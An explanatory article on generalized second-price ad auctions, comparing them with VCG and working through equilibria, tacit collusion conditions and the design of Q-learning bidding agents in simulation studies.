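# Do AI Bidding Agents Learn Truthful or Collusive Strategies? Testing Them in Generalized Second-Price Ad Auctions

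## How search ads are auctioned, and why truthful bidding is in question

Search engines and online shops earn money by showing ads alongside search results. They auction the ad positions each time somebody searches. In the usual format, the generalized second-price (GSP) auction, advertisers bid an amount per click, the highest bidder gets the best position, and each winner pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, describe algorithms as becoming the standard tool for such bidding. They and other researchers have run learning algorithms in repeated simulated ad auctions to find out whether the algorithms bid what a click is worth to the advertiser, settle on the bids that competing advertisers would reach, or keep their bids low together at the seller's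 expense.

Each position for an ad is a slot, and slots near the top of the page attract more clicks than those further down. A slot's clicks are the expected number of clicks on an ad placed there (called the click-through rate in the research papers). An advertiser's value per click is the most it would pay for one click. For example, if a shop earns 30 dollars on a lamp and one visitor in ten buys one, a click is worth 3 dollars to the shop. Truthful bidding means bidding this value. An advertiser's payoff is the number of clicks it receives times the difference between its value per click and the price per click.

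Each advertiser submits only one bid, although several slots are for sale. The standard analysis of the format, *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006), justifies this by assuming that a click is worth the same in every slot. It cites Nico Brooks, who found in 2004 that how often visitors went on to buy differed only moderately between positions.

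The example throughout is a small auction with three bidders, who value a click at 3, 2 and 1. The page has only two slots, so one bidder gets none. The upper slot gets 5 clicks and the lower slot gets 2.

### The Vickrey auction, where truth is the best policy

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey described a sealed-bid auction of a single item in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In this auction, a truthful bid is never worse than any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

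Suppose the page had only one slot. Of the rival bids, only the highest would matter to the bidder whose value is 2.

Suppose the bidder first bids too much, offering 2.50 for clicks worth 2. If the highest rival bid is below 2, the bidder wins whether it bids 2 or 2.50, and it pays the same price because the rival's bid sets the price. If the highest rival bid is above 2.50, it loses either way. Overbidding changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 2 and 2.50. If that bid is 2.30, the bidder wins and pays 2.30 for clicks worth 2, while a truthful bid would have lost and cost nothing.

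If the bidder instead bids too little, say 1.50, the outcome again stays the same when the highest rival bid is below 1.50 or above 2. If the highest rival bid is between those amounts, say 1.80, the bidder loses clicks it could have bought for 0.20 less than they are worth to it. Overbidding and underbidding therefore either make no difference or hurt the bidder, and the same reasoning works for any value and any bid. Economists say that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy here, and that the auction is incentive compatible. This is useful in practice because a bidder doesn't need to know or guess anything about its rivals.

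### Two ways to price several slots

There are two natural ways to extend Vickrey's rule to more than one slot. Both rank the bidders by their bids and assign the slots in that order, but they charge different prices. Here b₁ is the highest bid, b₂ is the next highest, and so on, while x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of clicks the first and second slots receive.

Under the GSP rule, the winner of slot i pays the next bid below for every click:

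> GSP payment for slot i = xᵢ · bᵢ₊₁

The second extension is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, named after Vickrey and two later economists. Here each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders. If the winner of slot i dropped out, everybody below would move up one slot. The payment is the value of the clicks they would gain, counted at their own bids:

> VCG payment for slot i = (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) · bᵢ₊₁ + (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₊₂) · bᵢ₊₂ + …

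The sum runs down to the first bidder without a slot, who gets zero clicks. Suppose all three bidders in the example bid truthfully.

| Bidder | Value per click | Clicks won | GSP price per click | GSP payment | VCG price per click | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 1.60 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Revenue | | | | 12 | | 10 |

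Bidder 2 pays 2 under both rules, which is what bidder 3 loses by missing out on a slot with 2 clicks worth 1 each to it. Bidder 1 also keeps bidder 3 out of that slot, a loss of 2, and leaves bidder 2 with 2 clicks instead of 5. Those three lost clicks are worth 2 each to bidder 2, a loss of 6. Bidder 1 therefore pays 8, compared with 10 under GSP. Both auctions are efficient because they give higher slots to higher-value advertisers.

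The VCG bill can be read as charging bidder 1 a price of 1 per click for its first 2 clicks and 2 per click for the 3 additional clicks of the upper slot. Each step up the page works like a small Vickrey auction for the extra clicks, and a truthful bidder moves up exactly as far as those clicks are worth their price. Truthful bidding is therefore dominant under VCG too. GSP applies the higher price to all 5 clicks, including the 2 that the lower slot would have supplied for less. Edelman and colleagues prove that, for the same bids, no advertiser pays less under GSP than under VCG. Because GSP charges the higher price for every click, a bidder can sometimes gain by bidding below its value and taking a lower, cheaper slot, so GSP is not incentive compatible.

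GSP's resemblance to Vickrey's auction has misled people. Google cited "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory" in its early advertising materials to reassure advertisers that they would not overpay. That reassurance would have been sound with a single slot, because GSP and VCG are identical in that case.

### How the GSP auction came into use

The GSP auction developed out of commercial practice, not theory. In the mid-1990s, websites sold ads through individually negotiated contracts that charged a flat fee per thousand showings, usually with a minimum of a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo, which was later renamed Overture and then became part of Yahoo, began to auction ads by keyword and charge per click. The highest bidder got the top slot, and every winner paid its own bid.

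This first-price rule proved unstable, as the running example shows. If bids move in steps of 0.01 and bidder 3 bids its value, 1, then bidder 2 needs only 1.01 to win the lower slot and bidder 1 needs only 1.02 to win the upper one. But bidder 2 would earn more in the upper slot at that price, so it bids 1.03, bidder 1 responds with 1.04, and they keep outbidding each other until bidder 1 reaches 1.60. Bidder 2 would then have to bid 1.61 for the upper slot and would earn 5 × 0.39 = 1.95, slightly less than the 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 it can earn in the lower slot by bidding 1.01. It therefore drops to 1.01, bidder 1 lowers its bid to 1.02 because that is now enough to keep the upper slot, and the cycle repeats.

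GoTo's advertisers did behave this way. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction*, recount how the cycles strained the company's servers and lowered its revenue. Faster bidders had an advantage, so advertisers spent money on bidding robots, long before such software could learn. Edelman and colleagues point out that a single fast robot could lower prices, because a slow rival who knows the robot will outbid it within moments has no reason to bid more than the minimum for the lower slot.

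Google launched its own pay-per-click auction in February 2002. Its designers recognized that a winner never wants to pay more than one increment above the next-highest bid, so they set the price there, and advertisers no longer had to keep lowering their bids by hand. Yahoo then adopted the same rule. It is less clear why neither company moved to VCG. Edelman and colleagues suggest that VCG is hard to explain to advertisers, and that switching would reduce revenue at first because advertisers used to bidding below their values might be slow to stop.

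### Who uses it now

Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz call GSP the de facto industry standard and list Amazon, Apple's and Google's app stores, DoorDash, Expedia, Indeed and Instacart among its users. *Targeting Information in Ad Auction Mechanisms* (2026) also treats it as the typical format for ads in search engines and online shops. Banner and video ads on other websites moved to first-price auctions, mostly in 2018 and 2019, according to *Second price* in the trade publication PPC Land.

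Google describes its auction as more complicated than the textbook rule. It ranks ads by Ad Rank, a score that combines the bid with the quality of the ad and several other factors. On its help page *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, Google tells advertisers that they pay the minimum needed to clear its thresholds and beat the Ad Rank of the competitor immediately below. The simple model still largely applies to this quality-weighted GSP auction, since Edelman and colleagues show that it has the same equilibria as a plain one in which each bid and each value is multiplied by the advertiser's quality score. Their result does not cover the element of chance that Google has added, which gives two ads with similar Ad Ranks a similar opportunity to win the position.

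Microsoft lists similar ranking factors for its search ads, but on price it says only that an advertiser never pays more than its bid. IAB Australia's guide for advertisers, *how search engine advertising auctions work* (2025), describes Google's model as second-price but for Microsoft gives only the same limit. The guide's working group included people from Google and Microsoft. Decarolis and colleagues still classify Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as using a GSP auction.

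Amazon stated in 2026 that it had used a form of generalized second-price (GSP) auction since 2006. It said that a winner now pays either a "soft reserve price", which is Amazon's real-time estimate of what the placement is worth, or its own bid, whichever is lower. That description does not directly mention the next bid below the winner's. The Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, has joined 22 states in suing Amazon over the change. *Ads in ChatGPT* says that OpenAI, a newer seller, uses a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" to choose ads for its chatbot. The plain GSP rule is therefore best treated as the common core of these systems, with each company adding its own parts.

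### Repeated play and tacit collusion

A set of bids is a one-shot equilibrium if no bidder could gain by changing its own bid in a single auction while the others keep theirs (game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium of the stage game). The GSP auction has many such equilibria, whereas GoTo's first-price auction had none in fixed bids, which is why its bids kept cycling.

Search advertisers, however, compete again at the next search for the same keyword, often within seconds, and can change their bids in between. The case-by-case argument for truthful bidding does not account for this repeated play, in which today's bid may affect what rivals bid tomorrow. Even in a Vickrey or VCG auction, truthful bidding is guaranteed to be a best strategy only within a single round.

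This link between rounds makes tacit collusion possible. In tacit collusion, bids stay below the competitive level without any agreement, because each bidder has reason to expect that bidding higher would leave it worse off later. Bidders are buyers, so they collude by bidding low, rather than by keeping prices high as shops do, and the seller is the first to lose.

Suppose the bids in the example were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. GSP revenue would be 5 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.10 = 1.20, a tenth of the truthful figure. Bidder 2 would earn 3.80 a round in the lower slot. By bidding 0.40, it could win the upper slot at 0.30 per click and earn 8.50 for one round. But if the others return to truthful bids in response, and bidder 2 does the same, it earns only 2 in each later round. After three such rounds, it has earned less in total than if it had kept its bid at 0.20. Bidder 3 is harder to keep in this arrangement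 because it wins nothing at these bids and so has nothing to lose by raising its own. It would need an occasional turn in one of the slots.

Edelman and colleagues recognised that repeated play allows a very large number of equilibria, including ones in which bidders punish each other for bidding high. They set these aside because such strategies are complicated and need precise knowledge of the market. Robots could in theory carry them out, but search engines had to authorise bidding software and were unlikely to permit programs that cut their revenue. That was a reasonable view in 2006, when somebody would have had to write the collusive strategy into the software. A learning algorithm might arrive at one by trial and error, so its code would contain no collusive instructions for a search engine to reject.

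One can test whether it does so, and the GSP auction is a convenient place to do it. Its rules fix who wins and what each winner pays, so a simulation can apply them directly, whereas studies of algorithmic pricing in shops must first assume how customers respond to prices. Given the values and the clicks, a researcher can also calculate in advance what truthful and competing bidders would pay, including in a competitive GSP equilibrium that yields the same 10 as truthful bidding under VCG. Bidding is repeated in the real market too. Amazon reports that from 2019 to 2024, on active campaigns, 80 percent of bid changes on clicked search ads for products came within a day of an earlier change.

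The VCG auction serves as the control. It has the same slots, bidders and ranking by bids as GSP and differs only in what winners pay, which is why Decarolis and colleagues ran their algorithms in both. If an algorithm bids below its value in GSP but truthfully in VCG, the GSP payment rule is the likely reason. If it bids low in both, the reason must be how it learns or what it has learned about its rivals' behavior.

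## Working out what competitive and collusive bidders would bid

To judge a learning algorithm's bids, we need to know what truthful, competing and colluding bidders would each bid in the same auction. In the running example, GSP gives bidders no incentive to bid below their value when everybody is truthful. Bidder 1 then earns 5 × (3 − 2) = 5 in the upper slot and would earn only 2 × (3 − 1) = 4 in the lower one. This incentive does arise in a slightly larger auction, where four bidders value a click at 100, 90, 60 and 30, and the page has three slots with 4, 2 and 1 clicks.

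### When a truthful bid costs money

If all four bid truthfully, bidder 1 wins the top slot, pays 90 for each of its 4 clicks and earns 4 × 10 = 40. If it bids 80 instead, it drops to the second slot, where it gets 2 clicks at 60 each and earns 2 × 40 = 80, twice as much.

Under VCG, the same move would be a mistake. In the top slot, bidder 1 pays 2 × 90 + 1 × 60 + 1 × 30 = 270 for clicks worth 400 to it, a gain of 130. In the second slot, it pays 60 + 30 = 90 for clicks worth 200, a gain of 110. The 2 extra clicks in the top slot are worth 200 to bidder 1. They add 180 to its payment under VCG but 240 under GSP (from 120 to 360), because the higher GSP price applies to all 4 clicks.

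When its rivals bid truthfully, the top bidder earns more in the second slot whenever x₂(v₁ − v₃) is larger than x₁(v₁ − v₂), where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three highest values. This tends to happen when the two slots get similar numbers of clicks, or when the runner-up's value is close to the top bidder's. Edelman and colleagues give an extreme case, with 200 clicks an hour in the first slot, 199 in the second, and values of $10, $4 and $2. The top bidder earns $1,200 an hour by bidding truthfully, but would earn $1,592 by bidding $3, even with one click fewer.

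Even in the running example, bidding truthfully works well for bidder 1 only because of what the others bid. If bidder 2 bid 2.40, bidder 1 would earn more in the lower slot (4) than in the upper one (3). A competitive bidder's best bid therefore depends on its rivals' bids, so a prediction has to cover all the bids at once.

### Many equilibria

The natural prediction is a one-shot equilibrium. Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, writes down the conditions for one. A bidder that moves down to a lower slot pays what the present occupant of that slot pays. A bidder that moves up has to beat the occupant's bid, and then pays that bid, which is more than the occupant was paying. For the bidder in slot s, with value vₛ, this gives two conditions:

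> No gain from moving down to slot t: xₛ(vₛ − bₛ₊₁) ≥ xₜ(vₛ − bₜ₊₁)
>
> No gain from moving up to slot t: xₛ(vₛ − bₛ₊₁) ≥ xₜ(vₛ − bₜ)

Many sets of bids satisfy both. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, run the three-bidder example on a grid of 15 permitted bids, from 0.2 to 3 in steps of 0.2, and break ties at random. If bidder 1 bids 3, the slots go to bidders 1 and 2 in that order, and nobody bids above its value, then 27 pairs of bids from bidders 2 and 3 form an equilibrium. These include truthful bidding, and their revenues range from 5.4 to 12.

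To narrow the set of equilibria, Edelman and colleagues ask which bids could be stable if advertisers can change them at any time. In the equilibrium where bidder 2 bids 1.0 and bidder 3 bids 0.2, bidder 2 gets the lower slot at 0.2 per click and earns 2 × 1.8 = 3.6. Bidder 2 can raise its bid to 1.2 without paying more, which increases the price bidder 1 pays. Bidder 1 can retaliate by bidding just under 1.2, which moves bidder 2 into the upper slot at that price. But bidder 2 would then earn about 5 × 0.8 = 4, more than before. Bidder 2 can therefore safely raise bidder 1's price, so the original bids are unlikely to last.

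An equilibrium is locally envy-free if nobody is in that position, meaning that no bidder would prefer the slot just above its own at the price its occupant now pays. That price is the bidder's own bid, so the condition for the bidder in slot i is:

> xᵢ(vᵢ − bᵢ₊₁) ≥ xᵢ₋₁(vᵢ − bᵢ)

The condition also applies to the first bidder without a slot, which gets zero clicks and so must bid at least its value. Varian independently found the same set of equilibria and called them symmetric, because the same condition applies to moves up and moves down. Only three of the 27 equilibria on the grid meet it. In all three, bidder 3 bids 1, while bidder 2 bids 1.6, 1.8 or 2.0, giving revenues of 10, 11 and 12 respectively.

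### The competitive benchmark

The lowest of these revenues comes from bids at which each bidder is exactly indifferent between its own slot and the one above. Replacing the inequality with an equals sign and solving for the bid gives a recursion:

> bᵢ = vᵢ − (xᵢ / xᵢ₋₁)(vᵢ − bᵢ₊₁)

The calculation starts at the bottom of the page and moves up. In the four-bidder auction, bidder 4 has no slot and bids its value, 30. Bidder 3 bids 60 − ½ × (60 − 30) = 45, and bidder 2 bids 90 − ½ × (90 − 45) = 67.5. Bidder 1 can bid anything above 67.5, since nobody's price depends on its bid. Revenue is 4 × 67.5 + 2 × 45 + 1 × 30 = 390, compared with 510 if all four bid truthfully. Bidder 1 now earns 4 × 32.5 = 130 in the top slot and would earn 2 × 55 = 110 in the second, so it no longer has a reason to move down.

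These are the same 130 and 110 as under VCG. To see why, multiply the recursion by xᵢ₋₁:

> xᵢ₋₁ · bᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ) · vᵢ + xᵢ · bᵢ₊₁

The left side is the GSP payment of the bidder in slot i − 1. The right side is the value that bidder i loses by being one slot lower, plus bidder i's own GSP payment. Bidder 1, for example, pays 2 × 90 plus bidder 2's payment, which is 1 × 60 plus bidder 3's payment of 30. The total, 270, is what bidder 1 would pay under VCG if everyone bid truthfully. Under VCG the auctioneer calculates these losses from truthful bids, whereas under GSP the bidders lower their bids until the simpler price rule gives the same bill.

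Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz prove that this holds for any number of slots, and that no other locally envy-free equilibrium gives the seller less revenue. Researchers therefore use this equilibrium as the competitive benchmark and usually call it EOS. In the running example, bidder 3 bids 1 and bidder 2 bids 2 − ⅖ × (2 − 1) = 1.6, for a revenue of 5 × 1.6 + 2 × 1 = 10. Varian also works out the highest revenue that a locally envy-free equilibrium can produce, which would be 17 here. Learning agents are unlikely to reach that equilibrium, because bidder 3 would have to bid 2 for clicks worth 1 to it.

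### A revenue scale for the running example

Four sets of bids serve as reference points on the scale. The table lists what each bidder earns and, after the slash, what it would earn from its best alternative. Bidder 1's is to drop to the lower slot, bidder 2's is to take the upper slot, and bidder 3's is to take either slot.

| Revenue | Bids of 1, 2 and 3 | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
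| 12 (all truthful) | 3, 2, 1 | 5 / 4 | 2 / −5 | 0 / −2 |
| 10 (competitive benchmark) | 3, 1.6, 1 | 7 / 4 | 2 / −5 | 0 / −1.2 |
| 5.4 (lowest efficient one-shot equilibrium) | 3, 1, 0.2 | 10 / 5.6 | 3.6 / −5 | 0 / 0 |
| 2.4 (same order, lowest bids) | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 13 / 5.6 | 3.6 / 7 | 0 / 2 |

In the first three rows, no bidder can gain by changing its bid, so the bids can persist even among bidders who care only about the current auction. Bidder 3 keeps revenue from falling below 5.4 when this condition holds. If bidder 2 bid 0.8, bidder 3 could outbid it and buy clicks worth 1 for 0.8 each. Bidder 2 must therefore bid at least 1 to keep its slot, while bidder 3 can bid as little as the grid allows. The price per click is then 1 for the upper slot and 0.2 for the lower, so the seller collects 5 from the upper slot and 0.4 from the lower, for a total of 5.4.

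An inefficient equilibrium gives the same revenue. In it, bidder 2 bids 2 and wins the upper slot, bidder 1 bids 1 and wins the lower slot, and bidder 3 bids 0.2. Bidder 1 earns 5.6 and would earn only 5 by outbidding bidder 2. Revenue alone does not distinguish the two outcomes, so it is worth also recording who wins each slot.

In the fourth row, by contrast, bidder 2 could nearly double its earnings by bidding 0.8, and bidder 3 could earn 2 instead of nothing. Bidders who considered only the current auction would change their bids, so revenue could stay at 2.4 only if bidders feared the consequences in later rounds.

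The grid allows the seller's revenue to fall even lower, to 1.4, if all three bidders bid 0.2 and the slots are assigned at random. But bidder 1 would then win each slot only a third of the time and earn about 6.5 a round on average. It earns 7 at the competitive benchmark, so it would have no reason to join such a scheme.

### Is 10 the right competitive level?

Of the 27 equilibria on the grid, 20 produce revenue below 10, so anyone who treats 10 as the competitive level has to explain why competing bidders would reach an equilibrium with that revenue. Lucier, Paes Leme and Tardos observe in *On Revenue in the Generalized Second Price Auction* that most early work on GSP revenue looked only at envy-free equilibria, before turning to the others themselves.

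The squeezing argument doesn't fully explain why a bidder would bid higher, because raising its bid to squeeze the one above gains it nothing unless that rival reacts. In the 5.4 equilibrium, bidder 3 earns zero whether it bids 0.2 or 0.8, so its earnings give it no incentive to move towards 1. Varian offers a different reason. The benchmark bid is the highest one that cannot leave a bidder worse off if it unexpectedly moves up a slot. Bidding that much doesn't change what the bidder pays while it keeps its current position, and it helps if a rival's bid drops. If bidder 2 bids 0.6, for example, bidder 3 wins a profitable slot if it is already bidding 1 but not if it is bidding 0.2. Learning algorithms create many such chances for each other because they try random bids while they learn.

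Varian also reports that equilibria of this kind describe the basic properties of prices in Google's auction reasonably accurately. He tests whether each extra click costs more as an advertiser moves up the page. It must in a symmetric equilibrium, because otherwise some advertiser would have passed up cheap clicks to buy expensive ones. This evidence supports the envy-free set as a whole but doesn't single out its lowest member. To support choosing the lowest, Decarolis and colleagues cite the search engines' own advice, including a Google tutorial in which Varian teaches advertisers to bid this way.

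The other common objection is that the calculation assumes bidders know each other's values, which real advertisers do not. Edelman and colleagues reply with an imaginary auction in which a clock shows a rising price and bidders drop out one by one. The last to leave gets the top slot, and each bidder pays the price at which the one below it dropped out. In the four-bidder example, bidder 4 leaves at 30. The others see this, and bidder 3 leaves at 45, the price at which it is indifferent between the third slot at 30 and the second slot at 45. Bidder 2 then leaves at 67.5. Each bidder needs to know only its own value, the number of clicks each slot gets and the last drop-out price, yet the outcome matches the benchmark. Edelman and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium in which drop-out prices vary continuously with values, and that no bidder would regret its choice after learning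 the others' values. The clock, which real search auctions lack, is meant as a stand-in for the way bids settle over time.

The model in *On Best-Response Bidding in GSP Auctions* (Cary, Das and colleagues, 2007) is closer to how advertisers actually adjust their bids. One randomly chosen bidder at a time may change its bid. It sees the others' current bids but not their values, assumes those bids will stay the same, and picks the most profitable slot. A range of bids would win that slot, and the bidder chooses the one that would make it equally happy with that slot at the price it expects to pay or the slot above at a price equal to its own bid. The paper calls this rule balanced bidding and proves that it leads to the benchmark with probability 1. Bidders who followed it would not stay at 2.4, because bidder 3, facing bids of 0.6 and 0.4, would bid for the upper slot, where it could earn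 2.

This result supports the benchmark less than it seems to, because the rule already includes the indifference that defines the benchmark. A rule that chose a different bid within the winning range could lead to different final bids. With three or more slots, balanced bidding may also never settle if all bidders update at once. Cary and colleagues could guarantee that it settles in that case only by forbidding bidders to aim for a higher slot than the one they hold.

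Other researchers have built the uncertainty into the model. Athey and Nekipelov add more realistic features of the bidding environment and find that the multiple equilibria disappear. *Simulation-Based Game Theoretic Analysis of Keyword Auctions with Low-Dimensional Bidding Strategies* (2012) models bidders who don't know their rivals' values and who each bid a fixed fraction of their own. As competition grows, equilibrium bids move closer to bidders' true values, but the amount an advertiser could gain by not bidding truthfully, if anything, increases.

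A revenue of 10 is thus a reasonable benchmark for competition, though not the only one. Revenue well below 10 could mean that the agents are colluding, or that they have settled on a lower-revenue one-shot equilibrium, which doesn't depend on the threat of retaliation. Revenue below 5.4 rules out a one-shot equilibrium, but it could still result from agents learning poorly rather than colluding.

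### What it takes to keep bids at the bottom

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* and other studies of repeated auctions define tacit collusion by revenue. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), the term covers any equilibrium of the repeated auction that brings in less than repeating the one-shot equilibrium would. For GSP this leaves open which one-shot equilibrium to compare with. A stricter approach looks at what keeps the bids low. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) states the condition for collusion to hold, which applies to every bidder at every point in the game:

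> gain from deviating now ≤ loss from the punishment that follows

Whether this holds depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a bidder gives to the next round's earnings relative to the current round's. Earnings three rounds away are multiplied by δ³.

The running example does not satisfy the condition as shown in the table, but it can be changed to do so. Bidder 2's temptation to take the upper slot is easy to remove. Bidder 1's bid sets nobody's price, so it can bid 3 instead of 0.6, which puts the upper slot out of bidder 2's reach and leaves revenue at 2.4. Bidder 3 is the obstacle because it has nothing to lose. It could bid 0.6, take the lower slot at a price of 0.4 and earn 1.2, however patient the others are.

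An occasional turn in the lower slot can change that. Suppose that in every fourth round bidders 2 and 3 swap bids, so that bidder 3 gets the lower slot at 0.2 and earns 1.6. If anybody deviates, all three go back to the benchmark bids for good. Bidder 3 is most tempted right after its turn, when the next one is furthest away. It can take 1.2 now and nothing afterwards, or wait for 1.6 three rounds later and every fourth round after that. Waiting is at least as good if

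> 1.6 · δ³ / (1 − δ⁴) ≥ 1.2

which is true once δ reaches about 0.78. Bidder 2 has to sit out one round in four, when it could grab 3.2 by deviating. It earns 2.7 a round on average under the scheme and 2 at the benchmark, and it goes along once δ is about 0.76. In most of their experiments, Decarolis and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.95, so impatience alone would not rule out this kind of collusion. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* describes a similar arrangement for two bidders and a single item, in which the winner of one auction lets the other win the next.

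The scheme also depends on what the bidders expect to happen after it breaks down. If they expected bids to settle at the 5.4 equilibrium, bidder 2 would break the scheme at once, because it would then earn 3.6 a round instead of the 2.7 it earns by cooperating. Having many one-shot equilibria therefore makes competition harder to define and also affects which threats can support collusion.

Vorobeychik and Reeves (2007), in *Equilibrium Analysis of Dynamic Bidding in Sponsored Search Auctions*, used simulations to examine whether bidders would stick to particular strategies. They first tested several rules from a class that Cary and colleagues had introduced. One rule whose bids converge was highly stable, meaning bidders had little to gain by abandoning it. Another gave every bidder high payoffs but was not sustainable in equilibrium. They then constructed a collusive strategy for a repeated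 game in which bidders know each other's values. This strategy gave all the bidders high payoffs and, in their simulations, was sustainable over a range of settings. *A Novel Bid Optimizer for Sponsored Search Auctions* (2009) cites this result as evidence that advertisers could collude stably against a search engine even though they compete with one another.

The simulations show that collusion in a repeated GSP auction can survive once it is in place, but not that bidders would find it, since the researchers wrote the strategy themselves. Theory is little help in predicting what bidders will find, because a repeated auction has so many equilibria. *Bounding the inefficiency of outcomes in generalized second price auctions* (2012) calls the full range of equilibria "very rich" and studies a particular kind of learning behavior instead.

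More recent theory suggests that the answer depends on the learning algorithm. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) analyzes games with several equilibria and finds that the way an algorithm explores determines which one it ends up playing. It applies the analysis to firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce, not to auctions. For these firms, every outcome that persists in the long run is collusive under suitable conditions on how patient they are, how much of the past they remember, what they can observe and how they learn.

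## Choosing the learning agents and setting them up

If the learning algorithm determines which equilibrium bidders reach, a test's results apply primarily to the algorithms and settings tested. Researchers studying GSP auctions have mostly used Q-learning, multiplicative weights or a small neural network, and they usually start with Q-learning. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* argues that more sophisticated algorithms build on Q-learning, so its behavior should give some idea of theirs. Decarolis and colleagues add that it has only a few settings, each with a clear economic meaning, and that its learning process is easy to inspect.

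### How a Q-learner revises its estimates

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognize, called a state, and a column for each bid it can make. The number in a cell, Q(s, b), is the agent's estimate of its total discounted earnings from now on if it bids b in state s and then always makes the bid with the highest estimate. The agent doesn't need to know the rules of the auction. It makes a bid, sees what it earned and which state comes next, and revises the cell it used:

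> new Q(s, b) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, b) + α · [r + δ · max Q(s′, b′)]

Here r is the reward from this round, s′ is the next state, and the last term is the highest estimate in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how much weight the new information gets, and δ is the discount factor.

Suppose that in the running example the state is everyone's last bid. Bidder 2 now bids 1.2, while bidder 1 bids 3 and bidder 3 bids 0.6. Bidder 2 gets the lower slot at 0.6 per click and earns 2 × (2 − 0.6) = 2.8. Say that its old estimate for this cell was 50 and that the highest estimate in the next row is 54. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is

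> 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (2.8 + 0.95 × 54) = 45 + 5.41 = 50.41

The estimates are this large because they cover all later rounds. Earning 2.8 in every round forever is worth 2.8 / (1 − 0.95) = 56. The reward adds only 0.28 to the new estimate, while 5.13 comes from another estimate in the same table, which may be wrong. Because updates draw on other estimates, profit lost to a rival's later response can lower the estimate for the bid that provoked it, but this takes many updates. If δ is zero, the agent learns only about the current auction.

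An agent that always made the bid with the highest estimate might never discover a better one, so it bids at random with probability ε, which falls over time as e^(−βt). In their experiments with 15 permitted bids, Decarolis and colleagues set β so that all bids are random at first, half are random after about 850,000 rounds, one in a hundred after 5.7 million, and 5 in a million at the end of the run, after 15 million. They let exploration fade almost completely because the agents are learning about each other. They report that even if a rival experiments in only 1 percent of rounds, the environment is too unstable for the algorithm to settle. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) instead never lets exploration fall below 2 percent, so that agents don't get locked into a poor outcome.

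### The cost of memory

If the state is everyone's last bid, three bidders with 15 possible bids each can produce 15³ = 3,375 states. Each agent must evaluate 15 bids in every state, so its table has 50,625 cells. The table grows quickly with more bidders or a finer grid. With five bidders and 25 possible bids each, there are 25⁵ = 9,765,625 states, and each agent's table has about 244 million cells.

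An agent has to use a cell many times to learn anything reliable about it. In the 15-bid experiments, the agents updated their least-used cells about 118 times on average and their most-used ones about 955,000 times. Decarolis and colleagues studied the five-bidder auction and five others in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, mostly with runs of 1.5 million rounds. Agents in the five-bidder auction revised one cell per round, so in a run of that length they could reach at most 0.6 percent of the table, and the rest kept its starting values.

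Researchers can shrink the table with a coarser grid or a coarser memory. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* sorts the average bid over the last 100 rounds into four bands and does the same with one other market condition, which gives 16 states. At the extreme, a stateless agent has no memory and therefore a single row of estimates. It can learn much faster, but it cannot punish a rival because its bid cannot depend on what the rival did in the last round.

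Giving agents memory can change the prices they learn to set. In the pricing game of *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026), agents with no history settled on the lowest feasible price, while agents that remembered more rounds learned to charge more. These results are averages of only six simulations. Removing memory also doesn't guarantee competition. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) reviews several studies in which memoryless Q-learners kept prices high even though they couldn't punish each other. This happened when the agents explored little and updated only the estimate for the action they had just taken.

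### Learning from bids that the agent did not make

The update above revises only the entry for the bid that the agent made. Economists call this asynchronous updating, and it requires the agent to observe only its own reward. Under synchronous updating, the agent also calculates what each of its other bids would have earned against the same rival bids, and revises the whole row. To do this, it must know the rivals' bids, the clicks each slot receives and the auction rules.

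In the example round, bidder 2 would have earned nothing by bidding 0.2 or 0.4. Each of the eleven bids from 0.8 to 2.8 would have earned the same 2.8, and a bid of 3 would have tied with bidder 1 and lost 1.1 on average. A synchronous learner gets all this from a single round, but it can't tell which of the eleven bids is best. Under the GSP rule many bids often earn the same, so the agent needs a way to choose between bids with equal estimates. Decarolis and colleagues had it choose at random, then repeated the experiments with agents that always took the lowest or the highest of those bids.

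The simulations in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation* probably applied the synchronous rule using, for each alternative bid, the state that bid would have led to. As written, the formula instead adds the same future term to every bid in the row, based on the state that actually followed. With that formula, the ranking of the bids would depend only on what they earn in the current auction, and the discount factor could not affect it. But the experiments show that setting the discount factor to zero changes the agents' bids.

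The choice of updating rule can matter as much as memory. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, found that sellers with synchronous updating could reach competitive prices, while asynchronous updating could lead to prices close to those of a monopoly. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) explains how this can happen when two firms choose between a high and a low price. An asynchronous learner's estimate for the high price stays favorable because it comes from times when its rival also charged that price. After a spell of undercutting, this estimate leads both firms back to the high price. A synchronous learner keeps calculating during such a spell that the high price would earn nothing, so its estimate falls and the firms don't return to the high price.

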